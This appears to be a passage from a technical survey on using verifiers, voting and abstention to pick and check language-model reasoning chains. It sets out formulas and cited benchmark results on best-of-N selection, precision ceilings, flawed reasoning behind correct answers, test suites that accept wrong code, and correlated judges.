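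The verifier is a language model that calculates the probability of a chain's reasoning given the question and the chain's final answer. Its training includes a penalty that pushes the probability of correct chains above that of wrong ones. Korman used it to choose one of 32 chains for each question (best-of-N), rather than to weight a vote. The results cover only questions with at least one correct and one wrong chain, because all selection methods do equally well on the rest.

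| Task | Correct chains | Questions | Random chain | Plain voting | Verifier, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown | Majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K | Minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K | Majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

Nearly all the gain comes from questions where the correct chains are a minority. If those questions make up a share $m$ of the total, the verifier gains $g$ on them, and it loses $\ell$ on the rest, the overall change in accuracy is

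$$\Delta = m\,g - (1-m)\,\ell$$

On GSM8K, $m$ is 0.30, $g$ is 19 points and $\ell$ is 7 points, so the overall gain is about 0.8 points. The verifier rescued about 27 questions and lost about 23. Korman reports overall figures of 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for plain voting, a difference of 1.1 points, which is within the noise. Over all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the gain would be about 0.4 points.

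With the same values of $g$ and $\ell$, this verifier would do worse than plain voting if correct chains were a minority on fewer than 27% of the questions. This helps to explain why verifiers tend to gain less with stronger generators, which leave fewer wrong votes to correct and more correct votes that a mistaken score can overturn.

On Countdown, the verifier raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 96.9%. Countdown is an unusually favourable test of verification because an answer is a full expression that contains much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. A program could also check a Countdown answer exactly by evaluating the expression and confirming that it uses the right numbers.

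Keeping the vote should reduce the losses on questions where most chains are correct, because one high-scoring wrong chain then has many correct votes against it. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gives some evidence for this. It compares process verifiers trained without step labels, using several training objectives. Two of them did worse than plain voting when they chose a single chain, but better when their scores were added up for each answer.

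Even a good verifier soon reaches the limit set by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct chain. Fadeeva and colleagues compared coverage with the accuracy of the Qwen generator's votes on random samples of 100 problems from each mathematical task.

| Benchmark | Plain voting | Weighted vote | At least one correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 40% | 45% | 46% |

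The weighted vote closed half of the gap on MATH-500 and five points of the six-point gap on OlympiadBench. These fractions are rough because there were so few problems, but almost all the remaining errors on OlympiadBench were on problems where no chain was right.

To get past this limit, a program has to change which chains the generator writes. In Fadeeva and colleagues' method, the verifier scores each step while the chain is being written, and the program tends to resample steps with low scores. A second model estimates whether the chain so far is likely to reach the right answer. The program then takes a plain vote over the finished chains. At one setting, this raised coverage on the same problems to 85% on MATH-500 and 52% on OlympiadBench. At the setting with the best overall accuracy, the method averaged 63.1% over the five tasks, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote.

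### Image questions and untrained scorers

Plain voting can be hard to beat with a scorer that was not trained to score answers. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images. The scores came from a prompted model or from the generator's own confidence, not from a learned verifier. The table shows accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, charts and other images.

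| Generator | One chain | Plain voting | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7% | **79.6%** | 75.4% |
| Mulberry-8B | 62.1% | **70.6%** | 64.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0% | **73.5%** | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8% | 84.4% | **85.8%** |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 68.3% | **72.5%** |

Ahmadpour and colleagues conclude that external verification gives open models their most reliable gains. But on MathVista, plain voting beat best-of-N by 4 to 7 points for all three open models, and best-of-N was ahead only for the two commercial ones. They also found that extra computation of either kind helped more on multi-step reasoning problems than on questions that mainly test perception.

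Prompted checks on text problems also give uneven results. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), the model Falcon-40B checks its own steps for relevance, consistency and, on mathematics problems, correct arithmetic. To pick one of 40 chains, the method combines these checks with a measure of how predictable the text is.

Compared with picking the most predictable chain, using the checks to pick one added 5.4 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on CommonsenseQA, but lost 3.7 points on StrategyQA and 8.8 on a task that involves tracking coin flips. Both methods pick a single chain, so these results don't show whether the checks would have beaten a vote.

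### When answers cannot be matched

All these comparisons use tasks with answers that a program can extract and match, such as a number or an option. Summaries, explanations and essays have no such answer, and two good ones will almost never have the same wording. If every chain counts as a different answer, the sum in the weighted vote has only one term for each:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a_i]\,w(s_j) = w(s_i)$$

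When all $N$ chains give different answers, plain voting produces an $N$-way tie, and filtered voting produces a tie among the chains that pass. Weighted voting becomes best-of-N for any weight that increases with the verifier's score. The verifier can still choose a response, but agreement between chains no longer protects against its mistakes.

Every attempted proof of a statement ends in the same conclusion, because the question supplies it. A vote on the conclusions would be unanimous even if every proof were invalid, and a vote on the full texts would be a tie. Labels based on the final answer can't train a verifier either, since valid and invalid proofs would get the same label, so the verifier has to learn from judgments of the reasoning itself. Proofs in a formal language are an exception, because a proof checker can test them exactly.

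Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to be less common in more complex fields than in MATH. Outcome verifiers would then lose one of their main advantages, because people would have to judge every solution, and also marking the first mistake would take little extra work.

Without a vote, the result depends entirely on the verifier, and the small verifier in DiVeRSe shows that the result can be poor. When answers can be matched, developers can compare a verifier with plain voting to see whether it does worse. For free text, they need another standard, such as human ratings.

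A program can still hold a vote on the verifier's judgments. *MR. Judge* (2025) trains a model to reason in writing about several responses and select the best one. A 7B version chose among four responses to each question in MM-Vet, a benchmark of image questions that tests text generation as well as skills such as recognition and mathematics. Its choices improved results in every skill category. The judge also became more accurate when it judged the same responses several times and the program took the most common choice, though voting would not correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time.

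For short free-text answers, a program may be able to restore the ordinary vote by grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "the Dutch capital" and "Amsterdam". Li and colleagues match reasoning steps in a similar way when they label training data. Grouping is less suitable for longer texts, which can agree on some points and disagree on others, so no single grouping captures what each text gets right.

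## Sound reasoning and the option to abstain

The accuracy figures so far measure how often the system's final answer is right when it must answer every question. A tutoring program also needs sound reasoning to show a student, and a medical program may do better to pass a doubtful case to a doctor than to guess. Verifier scores can help a system choose a sound chain from those that reached the winning answer and recognize when no chain deserves much trust.

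### Checking the steps behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested both uses on GSM8K. A fine-tuned DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters generated 96 chains per problem. They started their process verifier from the weights of their outcome verifier and trained it further on 1,560 chains in which people had marked the first major mistake.

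With either verifier, the program took a weighted vote and displayed the highest-scored chain for the winning answer. It displayed a random chain for that answer when it used plain voting. For each method, human raters checked every step of the displayed chain on 200 problems that the method had answered correctly.

| Method | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers | Range across raters |
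|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Weighted vote, outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Weighted vote, process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

The low end of each range includes only chains in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end includes those in which either did. The raters agreed on 87% of chains. But because most chains were sound, the raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34 out of 1. One rater rejected a chain because it contained a blank step, although Uesato and colleagues considered it correct.

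The ranges overlap, but they aren't confidence intervals, and the verifiers more than halved the error rate at both ends of the range. The two verifiers differ by about two chains in 200, too few to show that step labels helped. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all problems with both a right answer and sound reasoning, which rose from about 69% with plain voting to 81% with the outcome verifier and 83% with the process verifier.

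Some of the improvement in reasoning may come only from choosing which chain to display. The experiment did not include a plain vote with the verifier used only to make that choice.

### Why an outcome verifier can judge steps

Surprisingly, a verifier trained only on final answers improved the reasoning almost as much as one trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues compared the first verifier's prediction after each step with whether the final answer was right and with whether people had judged the steps so far to be correct. The predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

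Part of this gap is expected. If a chain makes its first mistake at step five, its first four steps are correct but have a final-answer label of 0. The verifier cannot predict the mistake from those four steps. But this doesn't explain the result at the last step, where the verifier has the whole chain. There, the two labels differ only for chains that reach the right answer through a wrong step, and the verifier still agreed more with the human labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer independently.

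They warn that this may be specific to the dataset. In GSM8K, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so final-answer labels are a good substitute for labels on the reasoning. On harder problems, more flawed chains may reach the right answer and be labeled correct in the training data. The steps may also be too difficult for the verifier to assess, making it more likely to rely on superficial signs.

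### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning on harder problems. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, and people checked the reasoning behind the right answers. Sampling more chains generally raised accuracy, but at every sample size accuracy was lower when only right answers with sound reasoning counted. For the 72B Qwen model, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On AIME, that share was lower for a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics than for the general-purpose 70B Llama model.

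In one AIME solution, the Llama model wrote headings for seven steps, such as deriving a formula and calculating a ratio, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245. In another, a Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$. It calculated the sum as 3.32 instead of 3.85, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

Chains that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning inflate coverage most, because a problem counts as covered if even one chain gets the answer right. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy on AIME was much smaller after people excluded flawed solutions. Some of the gap that a better verifier seems able to close therefore comes from problems the generator never properly solved.

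Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on final answers and sampled 1,024 chains for each AIME 2024 problem. Counting only chains with sound reasoning lowered coverage by 31.2 points, to 26.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, after checks showed that it agreed well with human experts.

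A "miracle step" is a jump from confused reasoning to a correct result. Mang and colleagues looked for a cause by making the model answer without reasoning and examining its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This suggests that the model sometimes recalls an answer from its training data and writes the reasoning around it, though the evidence is only a correlation.

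An ordinary 7B process verifier was poor at finding these flawed solutions, with an F1 score of about 0.38, compared with 0.69 for a model that scored each chain against criteria written for that problem. The second approach needs a stronger model to write the criteria, and about 18% of the chains that received its top score were still flawed.

Stronger generators less often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which their small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was flawed in 12 of o4-mini's 25 right answers, but in only 4 of GPT-5's 29.

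How often newer models reach the right answer through flawed reasoning depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two (about 1%). The other errors were in side remarks, reasoning that the model had repaired or was only exploring, or calculations that did not affect the result.

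In one of the two failures, the task was to count the values below 14 in a physical spectrum. The chain wrongly assumed that two of the values were identical, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

### What answer-only benchmarks miss

Two systems can have similar final-answer scores but differ in how well they reason. Uesato and colleagues also trained a generator on its own chains that reached the right answer, starting from five worked examples. With plain voting, it got 23.5% of final answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for the generator trained on human-written solutions. But 19.8% of its right answers had a reasoning error (7.9–31.7% across raters), compared with 11.4% for the other generator. One of its chains calculated that a boat taking on 0.2 litres of water per foot would take on 1.6 litres over 80 feet, then gave the correct final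 answer, 16.

An answer-only benchmark can also penalise a verifier for rejecting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, as happened with the ScienceQA question about guide words. The penalty is reasonable for a user who needs only the answer, but misleading for teaching or mathematical proof.

Showing a checker the correct answer doesn't fix this. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, having the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right, the share fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). There were only 24 such solutions, so a small benefit is still possible. Tests of process verifiers should therefore report results separately for flawed chains with right answers.

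The answer keys can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and judged the official answer incorrect or unphysical for 16.

### Declining the least certain questions

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, when the verifier's score is below a threshold. Uesato and colleagues applied the threshold to the score of the chain selected after the weighted vote, and set it so that the system declined a chosen share of questions. The table shows results for their process verifier, and its last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

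| Questions declined | Error among answered questions | Wrong answers given, per 100 questions | Right answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 14.1 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.9 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.8 | 36.7 |

Declining 30 questions at random would leave the error rate at about 14.1%, so the scores are quite informative. Even so, more than half of the withheld answers were right. Declining 50% of questions instead of 30% prevents only about one more wrong answer per 100 questions and withholds 19 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

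Declining to answer 30% of questions cut the fine-tuned generator's error rate by a factor of about five with either verifier, and cut the error rate of the generator trained on its own successful chains by a factor of about three. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the verifier's confidence is more reliable when right answers usually come with sound steps, but they did not test this explanation.

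Abstention requires scores that are comparable across questions, while best-of-N only requires the verifier to rank the chains for each question correctly. Suppose a verifier gives a right chain 0.5 and a wrong one 0.4 on an easy question, but gives two wrong chains 0.8 and 0.7 on a hard question. It picks the best available chain both times, but any threshold high enough to decline the hard question also declines the easy one.

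A system can use a verifier's scores to decide when to abstain if right answers rank above wrong ones, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. The scores don't have to be calibrated. If every right answer scores 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, the scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 separates them perfectly. Developers do need calibrated scores if they want to read them as probabilities. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process verifiers often overestimate the chance that an unfinished chain will succeed. A threshold of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy, and developers should set the threshold using questions with known answers.

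A generator can also score its own answers, but the benefit varies by task. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7B Qwen model answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, its error rate was 27.1% when the scores came from the model checking its own answers and 36.9% when they came from average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the rates were 39.5% and 44.4%, and total likelihood did better than both, at 37.5%.

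### Setting a limit on wrong answers

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, base abstention on the winning answer's share of the weighted vote:

$$\nu = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = \hat{a}} w(s_i)}{\sum_i w(s_i)}$$

In the earlier example with ten chains and $w(s) = s$, the answers A, B and C had totals of 1.50, 2.25 and 1.05. The correct answer, B, won with 47% of the weight, so a system with a 50% threshold would decline to answer.

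The developer first chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the probability of giving a wrong answer. The method takes $n$ calibration questions with known answers and finds the lowest threshold at which the system answers no more than a share $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$ of them wrongly. With 200 questions and a limit of 10%, this allows up to 19 wrong answers. Gu and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong answer on a new question is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible sets of calibration questions, if the new question comes from the same source. The limit applies to all questions, including declined ones, so the error rate among answered questions can be higher.

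They tested the method with 16 chains per question, weighted by a reward model's scores. The table shows results with a 5% limit.

| Benchmark and generator | Plain voting, no abstention | Weighted vote, no abstention | Questions answered, plain voting | Questions answered, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 87.4% | 65% | 80% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3% | 72.0% | 58% | 63% |
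| Hardest MATH problems, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 53.4% | 39% | 45% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 88.0% | 86.8% | 73% | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 88.3% | 87% | 86% |

Accuracy on the answered questions was between 90% and 96% with both kinds of vote. In the three MATH rows, the scores barely changed accuracy or lowered it slightly when the system had to answer every question. When it could abstain, they increased the share of questions it could answer under the same limit by 4 to 6 percentage points. A verifier can therefore help decide whether to answer even when it doesn't help choose the answer. With a looser limit of 10%, the small GSM8K generator answered 95% of questions and got 90.1% of those right.

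A simple condition determines whether abstention raises accuracy. Suppose the vote is right with probability $p$, and the threshold passes a share $t$ of right results and a share $f$ of wrong ones. The accuracy on answered questions is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p = 0.8$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, it stays at 80%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, $t$ and $f$ were close for every score that Gu and colleagues tried, so abstaining improved accuracy only a little.

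Vote share also fails to flag a wrong answer that every chain gives. If all 16 chains agree on one, its share is 100% even if the verifier scores each chain at 0.05. With a threshold on the best chain's score, as in Uesato and colleagues' method, the system would decline this question, but that threshold ignores how many chains agree. Requiring both a high score and a high share would catch both low scores and weak agreement, but the system would decline more questions.

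Strict accuracy targets can leave very few answers on which to base a threshold. Luo, Wu and colleagues set thresholds on the generator's stated confidence, rather than a verifier's score, to reach 75% accuracy on 1,272 medical exam questions, then applied them to another 1,273. One model reached 81.0% on the first set but 72.2% on the second. It answered 1.4% of the second set, or about 18 questions, so one more right answer among them would have met the target.

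### Declining most proofs

Proofs have no final answer to vote on, but a system can report only the attempts that a verifier accepts and abstain on the rest. In *QED* (2026), a verifier based on GPT-5.5 checked 214 attempted proofs from 18 research projects. It accepted 17, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. With so few accepted proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected attempts were sound.

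Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, analysed another system with less reliable checks, in which three language models had to approve each proposed solution to an open problem. One model approved three proposed solutions that another rejected, so using only the first model would have led the system to announce three false solutions. Requiring unanimity prevented this, but the program also counted software failures as rejections. In 10 of 12 checks, one of the models returned an error or an unreadable verdict, so the system could not have accepted even a correct proof.

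## How wrong chains that pass the verifier limit the gain

A program can keep drawing chains until the verifier accepts one, which doesn't take long on most questions. The accepted chain may still be wrong, and drawing more chains doesn't change how likely that is. So even as coverage approaches 100%, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted chains that are correct.

### A ceiling that more chains cannot raise

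Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of correct chains and a share $f$ of wrong ones. Let $a$ be the chance that a chain is correct and the verifier accepts it, and let $s$ be the chance that the verifier accepts it at all:

$$a = p\,t, \qquad s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

The program draws $N$ chains and returns one of the accepted chains at random. The verifier accepts at least one chain with probability $1-(1-s)^N$, and a share $a/s$ of accepted chains are correct. Iyengar proves that the chance of success is the product of the two:

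$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

A question counts as a failure if the verifier rejects every chain. The formula also covers a program that stops at the first accepted chain, because every accepted chain is equally likely to be correct. The formula assumes that the chains for a question are independent.

If 30% of chains are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of correct chains and 20% of wrong ones, then $a = 0.27$ and $s = 0.41$. The ceiling is $0.27/0.41$, or about 0.66.

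| Chains | Coverage | Chance that the returned chain is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

With a single chain, the verifier lowers accuracy, because it rejects some correct answers and there is no other chain to replace the wrong ones it rejects. Iyengar found this on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using a language model to score patches written by a 32B coding agent. With one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

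The ceiling is much lower on hard questions. The odds that an accepted chain is correct are

$$\frac{a}{s-a} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

The verifier in the example accepts correct chains at 4.5 times the rate of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that a chain is correct by 4.5. If only 10% of chains are correct, the ceiling is 33%, and if 1% are, it is 4%. To raise the ceiling to 90% when 1% of chains are correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct chains could accept only about one in a thousand wrong chains.

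A stricter threshold raises the ceiling only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Halving both acceptance rates in the example leaves the ceiling at 66% but lowers success with five chains from 61% to 45%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same limit by another route, for a program that samples until the verifier accepts a chain. When nothing restricts how far the program may depart from the generator's own distribution, their result for the remaining error is

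$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p\,(t-f)}{s}\right)$$

The difference $t-f$ is called Youden's index. If it is zero, the verifier is no better than chance and the error is $1-p$, the same as for a single chain. The program needs $1/s$ chains on average to get an accepted one. This is 2.4 in the example, so the program reaches its limit quickly.

Accepting a wrong chain does more lasting damage than rejecting a correct one, because a program can replace a rejected correct chain by drawing another. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows this with programs that share a budget of attempts among many problems and move attempts towards the problems that look solvable. Moving attempts still helped when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but the gain almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. At that rate, if a generator solves a problem in 5% of attempts, only about 51% of the accepted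 answers are correct, even if the verifier never rejects a correct one. Bae also tested learned reward models on hard problems and found that most barely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

### Voting among the accepted chains

A filtered vote doesn't level off at $a/s$, because with enough chains it settles each question almost always right or almost always wrong.

In the example, about 27 of every 100 chains are correct and accepted, and 14 are wrong and accepted, so a random accepted chain is right about 66% of the time. Even if all the accepted wrong chains give the same answer, a normal approximation suggests that the vote is right about 90% of the time with 40 sampled chains and 98% with 100.

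Now suppose that only 10% of chains are correct, with the same verifier. Of every 100 chains, it accepts about 9 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. If the accepted wrong chains all give the same answer, the vote is right about 13% of the time with 40 sampled chains and 4% with 100, while an accepted chain picked at random is right 33% of the time.

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two questions, both methods would score near 50%. The vote does better when the accepted wrong chains disagree. If the 18 wrong chains split evenly among three answers, each answer gets 6 votes and the correct answer wins with 9. A random choice doesn't benefit from this disagreement, because it ignores the other chains' answers.

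### Precision at the top of the score range

Best-of-N depends on how often the chains with the very highest scores are correct. A verifier can be accurate over most of its score range but poor at the top. In the following example, 30% of chains are correct.

| Verifier score | Correct chains per 1,000 | Wrong chains per 1,000 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
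| Below 0.6 | 60 | 590 | 9% |

Let $\pi_b$ be the share of correct chains in score band $b$, and $R_b$ the share of all chains that score in that band or lower. If the program breaks ties within a band at random, Iyengar's formula for best-of-N is

$$P_N = \sum_b \big(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\big)\,\pi_b$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the highest-scoring of the $N$ chains falls in band $b$. Accuracy rises from 30% with one chain to 56% with six, as the highest-scoring chain becomes less likely to fall in the lowest band. It then drops to 45% with 20 chains and 41% with 40, as that chain becomes more likely to fall in the top band, and approaches 40% as $N$ grows. Accepting every chain that scores above 0.6 and returning one at random would bring accuracy close to 69%.

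If the top band were 95% correct, best-of-N would overtake the random choice. Measures that average over the whole range of scores, such as the true and false acceptance rates at one threshold, don't show whether this is true. A developer has to check the few highest-scored chains on questions with known answers.

This would explain why best-of-N with the 6B verifier of Cobbe and colleagues got worse beyond 400 chains per problem. The verifier was trained on only 100 chains per problem, so the highest-scoring of several thousand chains may also be of a kind that was rare in its training data. Searching 100 chains already gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

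### Code that passes incomplete tests

The clearest measurements of this limit come from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. People wrote these tests, so they are not learned verifiers. They give only a pass or a fail, and in this experiment they never rejected a correct program, but they accept wrong programs when no test covers the mistake.

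HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with such tests, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to each. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to judge whether solutions were actually correct. In one HumanEval task, a program must return the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted every number to a whole number first, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

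Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when a weaker model wrote them. For several weak models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. No number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o's accuracy, because more attempts don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a reward of 1, each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of $c$, and each task with no accepted program a value of 0. With $c = 4$, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With higher values of $c$, it was sometimes best to make no attempts at all.

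The success formula helps to explain this. For a single task, the expected value of $N$ attempts is

$$\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)\left(\frac{a}{s} - c\left(1-\frac{a}{s}\right)\right)$$

The second factor is positive only if the ceiling $a/s$ is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% for $c = 4$. More attempts are always worthwhile on a task above that threshold and never on a task below it. There is a finite best number of attempts only when the same limit applies to a mixture of tasks. The first few attempts settle most easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

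The best number of attempts varied a lot between models and was often below 10. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate of wrong accepted programs climbed steeply with more attempts, while for the Code Llama models it rose slowly, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. These limits also depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If it is no worse, extra attempts at a task don't reduce the chance of success, and accuracy levels off instead of falling.

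The ceiling applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers, including a learned verifier with a threshold, but the specific numbers apply only to these test suites. A learned verifier produces a score, so a developer can tighten its threshold. Unlike these tests, a learned verifier also rejects some correct chains.

### Asking again, and shared blind spots

One remedy is to check each chain several times and accept it only if it passes most of the checks. This works well if the checks make different mistakes, but it can fail if most of them miss the same error.

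Iyengar studied this using published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The eight models were prompted to judge the answers, not trained as verifiers. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six of the eight models accepted the answer. Most additional verdicts on these answers would repeat the mistake.

Let $q$ be the chance that one check accepts a particular chain. If $q$ is above one half, the majority of many checks almost certainly accepts the chain, and if it is below one half, the majority almost certainly rejects it. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong chains that pass a majority of $k$ checks. With $k$ checks, the precision ceiling for a question is

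$$\frac{p\,T_k}{p\,T_k + (1-p)\,F_k}$$

It is lower than with a single check if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Repeated checking lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. If true acceptances grow by the larger factor, precision rises even though more wrong chains pass the verifier.

Suppose that half of all chains are correct and that a check accepts each correct chain 90% of the time. Half of the wrong chains are convincing, and a check accepts each of those 75% of the time and each of the other wrong chains 5% of the time, so one check accepts 40% of wrong chains on average. The majority of nine checks accepts 99.9% of correct chains and 48% of wrong ones. True acceptances increase by a factor of 1.11 and false acceptances by 1.19, so precision falls slightly, from 69% to 68%.

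If each check accepted the convincing wrong chains only 40% of the time, a majority vote over repeated checks would reject most of them, and precision would rise from 80% to 88%. The effect of repeated checking depends mainly on whether the most convincing wrong chains pass more than half of the checks.

Iyengar found one case of each kind. Each check used a judge picked at random from the eight, and the table compares one check with the majority of nine.

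| Measure | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | ×1.026 | ×1.07 |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | ×1.052 | ×0.75 |
| Questions with a lower or higher ceiling | 61% lower | 86% higher |
| Mean ceiling, one check | 0.718 | 0.569 |
| Mean ceiling, nine checks | 0.717 | 0.638 |
| Change in measured success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

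On MATH-500, the harm occurred on most questions but was tiny on average, and the extra checks were mostly a waste. On GPQA, the gain grew from 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers to 4.8 points with 64. Few people would have guessed that the extra checks would help on graduate-level science but not on school competition mathematics, so it is worth measuring the condition on labelled questions first.

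Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if the new ones resemble the old. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models tested, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provides 2.0 to 2.4 effective votes. Both papers study panels that evaluate language models, so the values may differ for verifiers of reasoning chains.

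### Weighting different verifiers

A better panel might use verifiers with different training and give the more reliable ones more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and prompted judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Weaver returns the response with the highest combined score, so it is a form of best-of-N.

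The difficulty is to find the weights without many labelled answers. Weaver first turns each verifier's score into an accept or reject vote and discards verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing. It then estimates the reliability of the others from how often they agree. If a share $\pi$ of responses are correct, and verifiers $i$ and $j$ make independent mistakes, the share of responses that both accept is

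$$\pi\,t_i\,t_j + (1-\pi)\,f_i\,f_j$$

Weaver can count how often each pair of verifiers agrees, and it estimates $\pi$ from a labelled sample of 1% of the questions. With enough pairs, it can solve for every verifier's true and false acceptance rates. It then uses these rates to calculate the probability that each response is correct.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report results in *Weaver*, a summary of the work, for 100 responses by Llama 3.3 70B to each GPQA Diamond question.

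| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 42.9% |
| Plain voting | 45.5% |
| Weaver | 72.1% |
| At least one correct response | 82.8% |

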